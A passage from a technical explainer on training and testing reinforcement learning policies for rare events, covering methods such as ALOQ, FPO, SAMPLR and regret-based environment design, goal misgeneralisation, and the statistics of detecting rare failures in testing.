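ALOQ then picks a policy by Bayesian optimisation, a method for finding the maximum of a function that is expensive to evaluate. It chooses the policy with the highest optimistic estimate,

$$\pi_{\text{next}} = \arg\max_\pi \left[\mu(\bar f(\pi)) + \kappa\,\sigma(\bar f(\pi))\right],$$

where μ is the predicted expected return, σ its uncertainty, and κ a constant that sets how much uncertainty counts in a policy's favour. A policy can win because it looks good or because the algorithm knows little about it.

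Next comes the parameter value, which ALOQ picks by Bayesian quadrature, a method for estimating an average from few evaluations. It selects the θ whose result would leave the least uncertainty about the expected return of the chosen policy:

$$\theta_{\text{next}} = \arg\min_\theta \mathrm{Var}\left(\bar f(\pi_{\text{next}}) \mid \text{data}, \theta\right).$$

In a Gaussian process, the remaining uncertainty depends on the settings of the new run but not on its result, so ALOQ can calculate that uncertainty before running the simulator. On the icy road, suppose the simulator has no random noise and the fast policy has already had one dry run. A second dry run would add no information, so ALOQ would choose ice for that policy's next run. If the simulator drew the surface from the prior, it would take 100 runs on average to get the first icy one.

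At each iteration, after running the chosen pair and updating the model, ALOQ makes a second run with the policy that currently looks best, because an early estimate of its return may be badly wrong. It again chooses the most informative θ for this run. ALOQ also stretches and compresses the axes of the policy and parameter spaces, because a standard Gaussian process assumes that returns vary equally smoothly everywhere. That assumption is false where a small change in θ turns a good run into a collision.

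### A robot arm and a hexapod

The robot arm experiments compare ALOQ with simpler methods. In the task with the breakable joint, the risk of breakage is 5%. In another task, the arm's distance from a wall is uncertain, and the arm has a 12% chance of hitting the wall if it moves to the position that would be ideal without it. The table shows the median expected cost of the final policy over 20 runs, so lower is better.

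| Method | Uncertain wall | Breakable joint |
|---|---|---|
| ALOQ | 8.9 | 7.7 |
| ALOQ with θ drawn from the prior | 16.4 | 15.4 |
| Bayesian optimisation that ignores θ | 40.0 | 100.6 |
| REINFORCE | 32.3 | 94.5 |
| TRPO | 28.3 | 148.0 |

Most of the improvement over plain Bayesian optimisation comes from recording θ and including it in the model, which the version with random θ also does. Choosing θ deliberately, as ALOQ does, roughly halves the remaining cost and makes the outcome more reliable. In the joint task, the upper quartile of the final cost was 16.7 for ALOQ, while about a quarter of the random version's runs ended at 102.7 or higher. Removing the second run per iteration raised the median cost in the wall task to 74.1.

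Choosing θ has a clearer benefit on a test function designed to contain significant rare events. About 4% of the prior probability falls in a narrow band where the returns are far larger than elsewhere. ALOQ reached a median value of 2.407, while both the version that samples θ at random and plain Bayesian optimisation reached 1.917.

In another arm experiment, the prior represents uncertainty about a fixed fact, the second kind of prior described earlier. The engineers do not know how much friction the joints have, and too much torque breaks the joints. They update a uniform prior over the friction with results from trials, using a simulator in place of the physical arm. The experiment compares a policy that is optimal for the most probable friction value with one that ALOQ finds for the whole updated distribution. The ALOQ policy had an average cost of 19.82, against 28.76 for the other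 policy, and very costly outcomes occurred in 0.2% of cases, against 4.2%. Like the slow car, it makes disasters rarer but does somewhat worse in ordinary cases. Its costs fell in the lowest range 61.3% of the time, against 67.1%.

The last experiment uses a hexapod, a six-legged walking robot whose legs may be damaged. Each of the front two and back two legs is short with probability 10% and missing with probability 5%, independently of the others, so there are 81 possible configurations. The reward is zero if the robot fails to cross a finish line within five seconds, and otherwise 100 plus a bonus for speed. ALOQ searched an existing archive of gaits and found one with a much higher expected reward than the gait found by the version with random θ. Paul and colleagues tried the best ALOQ gait on the physical robot, with possible damage limited to the two rear legs. They report that it "performed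 well" but give no measurements. The experiment is a mild test of rare events, since about 48% of robots have at least one damaged leg under this prior.

ALOQ cannot train a large neural network because Bayesian optimisation rarely works with more than about twenty inputs, and the computing time of the Gaussian process grows with the cube of the number of runs. ALOQ's theoretical guarantee is also incomplete, because existing convergence proofs for Bayesian quadrature do not cover active selection of points.

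### Fingerprint policy optimisation

Fingerprint policy optimisation (FPO), a later method by Paul and colleagues, divides the work differently. A policy gradient method, here TRPO, trains the network, which can have tens of thousands of adjustable numbers. Bayesian optimisation chooses only the training distribution, which a few numbers ψ describe. On the icy road, ψ would be a single number, the share of training episodes with ice. Each iteration has five steps:

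1. Choose ψ for the current policy π.
2. Run a batch of episodes with θ drawn from the training distribution $q_\psi(\theta)$.
3. Update the policy from this batch.
4. Estimate J for the updated policy under the prior p(θ), using new episodes.
5. Add the result to a Gaussian process that predicts the next policy's J from ψ and the current policy.

The aim in the first step is the largest value of J after one update,

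$$\psi_n = \arg\max_\psi J\left(\mathrm{POLOPT}(\psi, \pi_n)\right),$$

where POLOPT stands for the policy gradient update. OFFER looks for a distribution that makes the gradient estimate less noisy. FPO looks for one that makes the next policy better. It does not use importance weights, so its gradient estimates are biased towards the conditions that it oversamples. The scores in the fourth step restrain this, because FPO has no reason to repeat a choice of ψ that lowered J under the prior.

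The best ψ depends on what the policy can already do, so the Gaussian process needs some description of the policy. A full list of network weights would be far too long, so FPO uses a short summary called a fingerprint. The state fingerprint is a normal distribution fitted to the states the policy visits, such as positions and speeds, and the action fingerprint is one fitted to the actions it takes. Both also include the training iteration number, which was not enough on its own because the Gaussian process then treated all the variation in J as noise. The fingerprints discard most of the information about a policy, and the real distributions are probably not normal, but FPO only needs to tell policies apart well enough to predict which training distribution will help.

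The fourth step chooses which values of θ to run instead of drawing i.i.d. samples. If θ has finitely many values, FPO runs at least one episode at each, weights each return by the prior probability of its θ, and adds them up. If θ is continuous, FPO uses numerical quadrature, which approximates the integral over the prior from returns at selected points. On the icy road, one dry trip and one icy trip are enough to calculate the fast policy's expected return of 4.9 exactly. An average over 100 random trips would have a typical error of about 5 points, more than four times the difference between the fast and slow policies.

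This efficiency depends on knowing the prior and having few parameters. With ten values for each of six parameters, a full grid contains a million combinations. Paul and colleagues reply that θ usually has few dimensions in practice.

### Three tests of FPO

Paul and colleagues tested FPO on three simulated tasks, with ten random starts per method. They compared it with TRPO trained on the prior, which they call the naïve method, and with several alternatives. Enumeration computes the gradient separately at each value of θ and weights it by the prior, so every update includes the rare event. Random choice draws a new ψ at each iteration. EPOpt trains on the worst fraction of the episodes in each batch. The table gives median expected returns after training. The FPO results use the state fingerprint and the same optimistic selection rule as ALOQ.

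| Training method | Cliff Walker | Half Cheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO on the prior | −136 | 1,071 | −1,669 |
| Enumeration | – | 2,796 | 273 |
| Random choice of ψ | 359 | 2,133 | 576 |
| EPOpt | 282 | 4,066 | −1,607 |
| FPO | 442 | 5,464 | 674 |

In Cliff Walker, an agent starts near 0 on a line and earns a reward equal to its position at each step. The cliff lies between 1 and 2, and walking over it brings a penalty of 5,000 and ends the episode. The prior puts the cliff closer than 1.1 in only 1% of episodes. FPO trained on closer cliffs than the prior usually produces. The naïve method gave very uneven results, with a lower quartile of −1,479 and an upper quartile of 243. ALOQ also did poorly, at 57, because even this small policy has 47 parameters. When Paul and colleagues removed the penalty for falling, the naïve method became much more stable, but FPO still did better.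 Choosing the training distribution can therefore help even without a significant rare event.

In Half Cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner has a target velocity of 2 in 98% of cases and 4 in the other 2%, where reaching the target brings a large extra reward. The naïve method learned to run at about 2 and ignored the rare target. OFFER did hardly better, with a median of 1,097. FPO started with the rare target in half of its training episodes and later used it in about 60%. Its policy ran at velocities spread between 2 and 4.

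Enumeration reached only about half of FPO's return on this task, even though it includes the rare event in every update. This suggests that missing the event is not the only reason policy gradients fail. At a weight of 2%, the event contributes little to the gradient until the runner can collect the bonus, and the runner has little incentive to learn the necessary speed. This would explain why practising the event far more often than it occurs helps even when every update already includes it.

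In Ant, a four-legged robot moves in three dimensions, and any velocity above 2 carries a 5% chance of damage, which brings a large penalty and ends the episode. The naïve method improved for about 750 iterations and then got much worse, because its policy had learned to run faster than 2 but damage was too rare in training for it to learn the penalty. FPO kept the chance of damage in training at around 50%.

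Random choice of ψ eventually performed about as well as FPO on this task. Their medians differ in the table, but the version of FPO with the action fingerprint finished at 519, below random choice. Paul and colleagues found no significant difference between the two methods' final policies, which ran at almost the same speeds. They also trained policies with the chance of damage fixed at 30%, 40%, 50%, 60% or 70% throughout. All five eventually matched FPO, although they learned much more slowly at first. On Ant, a designer who knows which event to oversample can therefore get the same result by roughly guessing how often it should occur and training for longer.

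The Half Cheetah results give more support to choosing the distribution carefully. Random choice averages 50% there too, close to the 50–60% that FPO used, yet it reached less than half of FPO's return. This may be partly because random choice can jump from 5% to 95% between consecutive updates. Training at a fixed 60% would have helped to separate the effect of these jumps from the effect of careful choice, but Paul and colleagues report fixed rates only for Ant.

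### Training on the worst episodes

According to Paul and colleagues, EPOpt selects the worst episodes only after running the policy in simulator settings drawn at random from the original distribution. EPOpt is designed to achieve a high CVaR, so comparing it with other methods by expected return does not measure how well it does that.

Training on only the worst episodes in a batch gives rare failures more influence, but only if the batch contains them. If one trip in a batch of 100 is icy and is among the worst ten that EPOpt keeps, it makes up a tenth of the training data. But if no trip is icy, EPOpt trains on the ten least successful dry trips. In Ant, EPOpt ended almost as badly as the naïve method, which Paul and colleagues attribute to damage being rare in the batches.

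EPOpt also discards most of its simulations. In Cliff Walker, after the first 50 iterations, it updated the policy using only the worst 20% of episodes. In Half Cheetah, Paul and colleagues trained on the best 20% instead, because the rare event there is a reward. This version learned to use the bonus in many runs, and its median of 4,066 is well above enumeration's. However, it needed about five times as many samples as FPO, and its lower quartile was only 804.

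### Predicting which cases will be hard

More recent work tries to avoid running the episodes that an algorithm like EPOpt would throw away. In model predictive task sampling, a small neural network learns from past results to predict how badly the current policy will do at each parameter value. The algorithm draws a pool of candidate values, predicts the outcome for each without simulation, and trains on those with the worst predicted outcomes.

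The predictions are always slightly out of date, because the predictor learns from the current policy's results but chooses training cases for the policy after the next update, when a different case may be the hardest. *Bridging Risk Approximation Gaps in Model Predictive Task Sampling via In-Context Modeling* (October 2026) derives a two-part bound on the resulting error. The first part reflects the shortage of past results. The second is LηG, where η is the size of the policy's learning step, G is a limit on the size of its gradient, and L is a limit on how fast the result of any case can change as the policy changes. More data from the current policy would reduce only the first part.

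The paper's remedy is the in-context risk predictive model (ICRPM), which learns to predict the results of the following batch from the latest batch of parameter values and results. It trains on the last three such transitions and gives the older ones less weight. If the predictor captures the main direction in which results are changing, the term proportional to η is replaced by one proportional to η², which is smaller for small learning steps. The theory assumes that the predictor can do this, so experiments have to test whether it does.

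Those experiments cover five simulated control tasks, with ten runs per method. In three of the tasks the policy adapts briefly to each new case, and in the other two it must act immediately. The paper reports the mean return over the hardest half and the hardest tenth of cases. ICRPM had the best result in nine of the ten comparisons. On Lunar Lander, where engine strength varies, its mean return over the hardest tenth was 265.8, compared with 251.8 for the older predictor and 185.5 for training on random cases. On a walking task with varying target speeds, the corresponding figures were −1.5, −27.9 and −34.2. The exception was a reaching task, in which a method that optimises CVaR directly scored −26.5 and ICRPM scored −27.8.

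On the walking task, training took 8% longer with ICRPM than with random cases, and 34% longer with the direct CVaR method. Looking one step ahead seems to account for most of ICRPM's gain, since the older predictor still did worse when it had the same three batches of history but no look-ahead.

These results concern the hard end of ordinary ranges, such as weak engines and demanding target speeds, and the experiments do not include a catastrophic condition with a probability of 1%. ICRPM draws its candidates from the prior, and in the tasks with an adaptation period it draws 30 and keeps 20. If 1% of roads were icy, about 74% of these pools would contain no icy road. A larger pool would take little extra compute, because candidates need no simulation, but the predictor would also have to predict that ice is dangerous. According to the paper, predictions may be less reliable for regions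 that past training has barely covered, and under random sampling a rare condition is likely to be in such a region.

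## What happens when training oversamples rare cases?

Oversampling gives a policy practice on rare conditions but makes those conditions look more common than they are. Importance weights correct for this, and FPO scores each new policy under the prior. Many other methods do neither and train on whatever levels an algorithm picks. The effect on the policy depends mainly on whether it can observe the oversampled condition.

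### Unsupervised environment design

In unsupervised environment design, a term introduced by Dennis and colleagues, designers supply a simulator with adjustable parameters. A "teacher" algorithm chooses the parameter settings, or levels, that a "student" policy trains on, and can adjust its choices as the student improves. The simplest case is domain randomisation, where the teacher picks levels at random and ignores the student. In a maze task where the parameters are the positions of blocks, random placement rarely produces a maze because scattered blocks seldom form walls. A teacher rewarded for low student returns can make the level impossible by walling off the goal, so the student learns nothing.

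Their own method, PAIRED, estimates regret with the second agent mentioned earlier, the antagonist. Both agents run several episodes on each level, and the teacher's reward is the antagonist's best return minus the student's average return. The teacher gets no reward for an impossible level because both agents fail. If the task gives a higher reward for finishing quickly, the antagonist scores higher on easy levels, so the teacher gets the most reward from the easiest levels that the student still fails. Once the student masters those, the teacher has to find harder ones.

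Dennis and colleagues then tested the students on hand-designed mazes. Students trained with PAIRED solved the two hardest in 40% and 18% of trials. With the teacher that minimises returns, the figures were 10% and 0%, and with domain randomisation both were 0%.

Prioritised level replay (PLR) samples levels at random rather than building them, scores each by an estimate of how much the student could still learn there, and keeps the highest scorers in a buffer for replay. *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (2021) adds a robustness guarantee to PLR by training the student only on replayed levels and using new levels only for scoring. ACCEL, from *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (2022), also makes small random edits to the replayed levels and keeps the edited versions that score well. *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary*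 (2023) improved PAIRED with changes such as a bonus for varied behaviour, making its performance comparable to that of the replay methods.

PAIRED, the modified PLR and ACCEL share a theoretical guarantee. If teacher and student reach an equilibrium, where neither can gain by changing strategy alone, the student follows a minimax regret policy. For PAIRED, the teacher and the antagonist must also be playing their best joint response. Training may never reach an equilibrium. Even if it does, the student may do badly on ordinary levels, as in the T-maze example. To address this, Beukman and colleagues propose ReMiDi, which repeats the game on levels the teacher has not yet sampled. Each round tightens the bound on regret in the remaining levels.

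### When a shifted distribution changes the best policy

A policy can have this guarantee and still do badly in deployment, because the teacher's changing choice of levels, or curriculum, changes how often each parameter value occurs in training. Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2022) call this problem curriculum-induced covariate shift in *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design*. They too use the example of a car on roads that rarely have ice. If the teacher favours icy roads, the car may learn to drive slowly in fair weather.

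Bayes' rule shows when this happens. Let τ be the history, everything the policy has observed and done so far in the episode. The probability of each parameter value given that history is

$$p(\theta \mid \tau) = \frac{p(\theta)\,P(\tau \mid \theta)}{\sum_{\theta'} p(\theta')\,P(\tau \mid \theta')},$$

and the best way to continue maximises the average of the returns still to come, weighted by these probabilities:

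$$V(\pi \mid \tau) = \sum_\theta p(\theta \mid \tau)\, V(\pi \mid \tau, \theta).$$

P(τ | θ) and V(π | τ, θ) are both conditioned on θ, so neither depends on how often θ occurs. Training on q(θ) therefore changes the calculation only by replacing p(θ) with q(θ).

If the history is compatible with only one value θ*, then P(τ | θ) is zero for every other value, so θ* has probability 1 under either prior, p or q, and the best action is the same. If the history is compatible with several values, using q instead of p changes their probabilities and may change the best action. This argument assumes that q gives some probability to every value that p does. If training leaves out a condition entirely, the policy may fail there even when it observes the condition exactly.

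In the icy-road example, the prior probability of ice is 0.1%, and the fast policy is better under that prior. If half of the training trips are icy, the fast policy averages −245 and the slow one 5.5, so the car learns to drive slowly. The car could also have a warning light that comes on in 90% of icy trips and 5% of dry ones.

| | Probability of ice under the prior | Probability of ice in training |
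|---|---|---|
| Light on | 1.8% | 94.7% |
| Light off | 0.01% | 9.5% |

The car should slow down when the probability of ice is above the break-even value of about 0.79%. With the light on, the probability is above that value in both columns. With the light off, it is below that value under the prior but still above it under the training distribution, so oversampling makes the car drive slowly when it should drive fast. Oversampling changes the decision only when the light is off, but that is about 95% of trips, and the car loses nearly four points on each. This loss would not occur if the light were never wrong.

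Oversampling a rare condition can be harmless even when the policy can't observe that condition at all. If 1% of real trips are icy, a car with no ice warning light should drive slowly, and it learns to do the same when half of its training trips are icy.

### Fictitious transitions

The simplest remedy is to let the teacher choose everything except the hidden parameters and draw those from the prior. Jiang and colleagues call this naive grounding. It works well if the hidden parameter affects only the final reward, but if the parameter affects earlier events in the episode, the policy loses the extra practice that oversampling was meant to provide.

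In SAMPLR (sample-matched PLR), the student still gets extra practice on levels with unusual amounts of ice, which the teacher chooses. But at each step the algorithm works out how likely ice would be, given the history, if the level had come from the prior. It then draws a "fictitious" version of the current situation from that posterior, applies the student's action there, and trains on the resulting reward and next state. Meanwhile, the real episode continues on the level the teacher chose.

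The difference is that the teacher can make some histories much more common than under the prior, but the consequences of acting after each history still occur with the right frequencies. Since a policy can choose its action separately after each history, practising some histories more often does not change which action is best after each one. On a road that may have hidden ice, most of the extra practice would come after the car has begun to slip. Before that, the fictitious road is icy only as often as the prior implies.

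Jiang and colleagues prove that a policy optimal for this objective is optimal under the prior after every history that occurs in training. They also prove a stronger result for a teacher that finds the levels with the highest regret. If the student comes within ε of the best grounded policy on those levels, it is also within ε on the histories from every level. Ordinary training to within ε of the best average return gives a much weaker guarantee. If 0.1% of roads are icy, a policy can lose 1,000ε on icy roads while its average return falls by only ε.

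SAMPLR needs a known prior and a simulator that can be reset to any state. The experiments made the method's task easier than usual by using a second simulator as a perfect model of the environment and calculating the posterior exactly.

### Fruit and Formula 1

In the first experiment, an agent crosses up to eight rooms, kicking down locked doors on the way, and then eats either an apple or a banana. The apple is correct in 70% of levels and gives a reward of 3, while the banana is correct in the other 30% and gives a reward of 10. The agent cannot tell which is correct, so it does better by always eating the banana, for an average reward of 3.0, than by always eating the apple, for 2.1. Domain randomisation optimises for the right frequencies, but its agent struggled to get through the rooms, and its average return levelled off at about 1.0 after 200 million training steps. PLR did worst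 because its teacher kept changing which fruit was usually correct, as each change raised the student's regret. PLR with naive grounding, which is equivalent to SAMPLR in this task, did best. It varied the number of rooms but kept the apple correct in 70% of levels.

The second experiment puts invisible ice on a racing track. The car cannot accelerate or brake on an icy tile. The probability of ice differs between tracks and averages about 6%. SAMPLR starts from this average and updates its estimate for the current track using the tiles already visited. If 10 of the first 20 tiles are icy, for example, the estimate for the remaining tiles rises to about 31%. Jiang and colleagues trained each method for 5 million steps and tested it on longer tracks based on Formula 1 circuits. The table shows mean returns over ten runs.

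| Ice on the test tracks | Domain randomisation | PLR | PLR, naive grounding | SAMPLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in the prior | 581 | 543 | 618 | 616 |
| 20% of tiles | 332 | 323 | 363 | 393 |
| 40% | 95 | 43 | 75 | 195 |
| 60% | −76 | −115 | −79 | −1 |
| 80% | −131 | −151 | −139 | −111 |

SAMPLR's advantage is statistically significant on tracks with at least 40% ice, which is far more than usual. Under the prior, it does no better than naive grounding, and it took 42 hours to train, compared with 24 for the other methods. Designers who care only about expected return under the prior could therefore have used naive grounding here, which is simpler.

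In this experiment, PLR's students met less ice than they would have under random sampling, and the teacher's undersampling of this rare condition caused the harm. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the estimated regret was higher on ice-free tracks because those are easier to drive and yield larger returns. The experiment therefore does not demonstrate the overcautious driver of the original example.

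### Rare levels that expose a wrong goal

Oversampling can also prevent a failure that a high average return conceals. Suppose a simulated mouse earns a reward for reaching cheese in a maze, and in nearly all training levels the cheese is in the top-left corner. A policy that always runs to that corner scores almost perfectly. When the cheese is elsewhere, the mouse still navigates skilfully to the corner and ignores the cheese. This is goal misgeneralisation, in which a policy remains capable in a new situation but behaves as if it had a different goal. The substitute goal, here reaching the corner, is called the proxy goal.

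*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* examines which training objectives allow a policy to learn a proxy goal instead of the true goal. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the true goal. It is C-distinguishing if some policy optimal for the proxy goal falls more than C short of the best true return. Distinguishing levels make up a share s of training and a larger share d of deployment, and all other levels are non-distinguishing. Training is imperfect, so it may end with any policy within ε of the optimum.

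The first theorem concerns maximising expected return. If returns lie between 0 and 1 and s ≤ ε, then at least one policy within ε of the best training score pursues the proxy goal optimally in deployment and falls more than dC short of the best true return there. This policy scores within ε of the best in training because it loses nothing on non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 on each distinguishing level, so its average loss is at most s. For example, if 1% of training levels have the cheese away from the corner and training stops within 0.01 of the optimum, the corner policy is an acceptable result. The theorem shows that this outcome is possible but not how likely it is, since it does not model which policies the learning algorithm tends to find.

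The second theorem concerns minimax regret. If a policy's maximum regret is within ε of the smallest achievable, its expected return in deployment is within ε of the best, for any distribution over the same levels and regardless of the share s. The theorem assumes that the policy observes the level, so a single policy could in principle be optimal on every level and have a maximum regret of zero. A policy within ε of that minimum has a regret of at most ε on every level, and therefore on average, however often each level occurs.

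The theorem also assumes an adversary that finds the levels with the highest regret, although if the adversary falls short, the bound weakens only in proportion. The designers must be able to simulate the distinguishing levels, and the reward must be correct in those levels. Getting the reward right there may be hard, because designers are more likely to misspecify it in corner cases they did not think about.

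If the policy does not observe the level, the smallest achievable maximum regret may be above zero, and the guarantee weakens by that amount. On the icy road without a warning light, the amount is about 4, which is what the slow car loses on every dry trip. So the theorem is compatible with the harm that Jiang and colleagues describe. Unlike the car, which cannot see the ice, the mouse can see where the cheese is, so the best action on each level stays the same however often a teacher moves the cheese.

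### How well practical methods do

The experiments used three grid worlds. In the first two, a mouse looks for cheese, which is usually in the corner in one world and on a dish in the other, where reaching the dish is the proxy goal. In the third, the mouse collects keys to open chests. Most training levels there have 3 keys and 10 chests, so collecting every key makes sense, but the distinguishing levels, which separate the proxy goal from the intended one, have 10 keys and 3 chests. The share of distinguishing levels in training ranged from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% for comparison, and the tests used only distinguishing levels.

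Domain randomisation misgeneralised in the corner and keys tasks until the share of distinguishing levels reached about 10%, while 1% was enough in the dish task. PLR and ACCEL generally did better because their teachers selected distinguishing levels far more often than random sampling would. In the corner task, all versions of both methods learned the true goal at a share of 1%, and some did so at lower shares.

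Practical methods fall short of the theorem, which holds for any share. PLR can replay only levels it has already sampled, so its teacher cannot increase the share of levels it never finds. ACCEL can make slightly altered copies of a rare level, but the edits in the main experiments never turned a non-distinguishing level into a distinguishing one. When the edits could make that change, ACCEL prevented misgeneralisation even if the original training levels included no distinguishing ones.

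The other weakness is the estimate of regret. The practical version subtracts the student's current average return from the highest return it has ever achieved on that level. If the student has never done well on a level, the estimate is too low, and the teacher passes over a level it should have chosen. This happened in the keys task, where distinguishing levels have few chests and the student is unlikely to get a high return by chance. ACCEL did worse than domain randomisation on that task. When a program calculated the true maximum return for each level, ACCEL learned the right goal in all three tasks at every share above zero, but few real tasks would allow such a calculation. Common regret estimates also tend to track the student's success rate.

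### Does a wider range help?

Designers without a teacher algorithm might widen the range of training conditions to include unusual ones. Hamed, Naik and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints*, tested this on 18 simulated control tasks with three different types of learning algorithm (PPO, SAC and TD-MPC2). They varied mass, damping, motor strength, friction and limb length as multiples of their normal values, drawing each uniformly from its range. One set of tests used values near normal, and the other, "shifted", set used only values further away, such as a mass of 0.70–0.85 or 1.15–1.30 times normal.

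| Training range | Mass | Friction | Covers the shifted tests? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No randomisation | 1 | 1 | No |
| Narrow | 0.85–1.15 | 0.70–1.30 | No |
| Moderate | 0.80–1.20 | 0.60–1.40 | Partly |
| Broad | 0.70–1.30 | 0.50–1.50 | Yes |
| Extensive | 0.50–1.80 | 0.30–2.00 | Yes |

Training on the two ranges that covered the shifted test conditions did not consistently give better results than training on the narrower ranges, even on those tests. In a task where a simulated finger spins an object, the narrow range gave strong results even though every shifted condition lay outside it. In tests near normal conditions, narrow randomisation often did better than no randomisation, but widening the range further could reduce the gain. None of the three algorithms consistently benefited more than the others.

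Hamed and colleagues explain that a wider range makes the task harder to learn and leaves less practice for each condition. If the five parameters vary independently, all five values fall in the shifted region in about 3% of training conditions in the broad range and about 0.2% in the extensive range. Both ranges include the test conditions, but the extensive range provides about a sixteenth as much direct practice on them. A regret-based teacher is supposed to prevent this loss of practice by concentrating on levels where the student can still improve.

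The study used only simulation, and each transfer result comes from the best of several training runs. The results therefore provide little evidence about how a typical run would transfer, or whether a wide range makes the outcome less reliable.

### How much oversampling needs correcting?

If designers want the highest expected return under the prior, they don't need to correct for oversampling visible conditions, such as the positions of walls and cheese, as long as training still includes the ordinary ones. They can oversample hidden conditions only up to a limit, which follows from Bayes' rule. If 0.1% of real trips are icy, a car without a warning light learns the wrong policy once ice makes up more than 0.79% of its training trips, about eight times the natural rate. With the light described above, the limit rises to 7%. If the light came on in 99% of icy trips instead of 90%, the limit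 would be 43%. Designers can therefore oversample hidden conditions more if they improve the sensors.

Calculating these limits requires the returns of both policies, which designers rarely know before training. They can instead draw the hidden parameters from the prior and let the teacher choose the rest, as in the fruit experiment. If the policy needs extra practice on a hidden condition, they can oversample it and correct for this with importance weights or fictitious transitions. They can also leave the training data uncorrected and compare the trained policies under the prior, although this helps only if one of the candidates is good.

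Under minimax regret no correction is necessary, and the slow car is the right result even at 0.1% ice.

A correction also relies on the prior being accurate. Jiang and colleagues give the example of a system trained to match an estimated distribution of user demographics. If the estimate is biased towards some groups, the corrected policy may be too.

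## How many tests drawn from the prior does it take to see a rare failure?

Testing policies on i.i.d. draws from the prior gives unbiased estimates of their expected returns, but a test set of ordinary size may contain no examples of the condition that determines which policy is better.

### The chance of missing a rare case

If a case has probability p, one random draw misses it with probability 1 − p. The draws are independent, so these probabilities multiply:

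$$P(\text{no such case in } n \text{ tests}) = (1-p)^n.$$

If each trip has a 1% chance of ice, the chance that 100 test trips include no ice is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 36.6%. In that case, the fast policy averages 10 and the slow one averages 6, so the designers choose the fast one, even though its true expected return is 4.9 and the slow policy's is 5.99.

For a 95% chance of meeting the case at least once, the designers need a miss probability of 5%. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 for n gives

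$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)},$$

which is 299 tests at 1% and about 30,000 at 0.01%.

Solving the same equation for p instead gives an upper bound on the failure probability after n tests without a failure. The bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n, because ln 0.05 is very close to −3. If the true failure probability were higher than this, a clean run of n tests would have had less than a 5% chance of happening. After 100 clean tests, the policy could still be failing on almost 3% of trips. (The 95% describes how reliable the procedure is. It is not a 95% probability that this particular policy is below the bound, which would also depend on what the designers believed before the test.)

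In these formulas, p is the probability of the failure, which may be much lower than the probability of the condition that causes it. If 1% of trips are icy and a car crashes on one in ten of those, crashes on ice occur on 0.1% of all trips, and it takes 2,995 tests to have a 95% chance of seeing one.

Designers who already suspect that ice causes failures can simulate one icy trip instead of drawing many trips from the prior. Testing takes many trips when nobody knows which parameter values cause failures, or when the tests take place on real roads.

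They also apply only if the draws really are independent, which repeated trips over the uninspected bridge are not.

### Estimating how often a failure occurs

Seeing a failure once says little about its frequency. In n independent tests, the number of failures has a variance of np(1 − p), so the observed share of failures has a standard error of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. Dividing by p gives the relative standard error:

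$$\frac{\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}}{p} = \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{np}}.$$

With 299 tests at p = 1%, this is 58%. To bring it down to 10%, the designers need 9,900 tests.

| Probability of failure | Tests for a 95% chance of seeing one | Tests for a relative standard error of 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 9,900 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 99,900 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 999,900 |

If a policy fails with a small probability p on each test, the relative error in estimating p from n tests is roughly one divided by the square root of np, the expected number of failures. A 10% error therefore requires about 100 observed failures. As engineers improve the policy, p falls and it takes more tests to collect those 100 failures.

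The icy road shows why a few failures may not be enough. In a set of 299 trips, the slow policy has the higher average only if at least three trips are icy. In 42% of such test sets, two or fewer are icy, and the designers choose the wrong policy. They are slightly more likely to make this mistake after 299 tests than after 100, even though they will almost certainly have seen ice. Mistakes are this likely because the true frequency of ice, 1%, is close to the break-even value of 0.79%. It takes about 6,000 tests to reduce the chance of a wrong choice to 5%.

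### When rare failures are also severe

Suppose ice becomes a hundred times rarer, at 0.01%, and a crash a hundred times worse, at −50,000. Crashes still lower the fast policy's expected return by five points per trip, to 5.0, almost the same as before. But 99% of 100-trip test sets contain no ice and average 10. Nearly all the others contain one icy trip and average about −490. The estimate is unbiased only because these errors cancel over many test sets, and no single test set gives a result anywhere near 5.

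The standard error of the average has risen from about 5 to about 50. In general, if a loss becomes rarer and proportionally larger, its share of the expected return stays the same, but the standard error grows as 1/√p, where p is the probability of the loss. The designers may not notice, because every return in a test set without ice is exactly 10, so an error bar calculated from the data has zero width.

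If losses have no upper limit, estimates of the expected loss improve only slowly with more testing. For example, accidents might come in grades, each with ten times the loss of the grade below and one-twentieth as likely. A grade 1 accident has a loss of 10 points and a probability of 1/20, and a grade 2 accident has a loss of 100 points and a probability of 1/400. The grades contribute 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and so on to the expected loss, for a total of 1. About 95% of test sets with 8,000 trips contain nothing worse than grade 3, and they underestimate the expected loss by an eighth on average. In the remaining 5%, a single grade 4 accident adds 1.25 to the test set's average loss, which is more than the entire expected loss. Halving the typical underestimate takes twenty times as many trips.

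When losses are very large, a random test usually makes a policy look better than it is and occasionally makes it look far worse.

### Driverless miles

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND Corporation report, applied this arithmetic to self-driving cars, treating each mile as one test. Human drivers in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Showing with 95% confidence that self-driving cars have no higher a rate would take 275 million miles without a death, which is 3/p again. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

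That is the minimum, because it applies only if no one dies. With one death, the test requires about 435 million miles. The table gives the mileage for three kinds of claim, all at 95% confidence. In the last row, the test also has an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it is real.

| Claim about the car | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
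|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than this, given no failures | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate known to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate 20% lower than human drivers' | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

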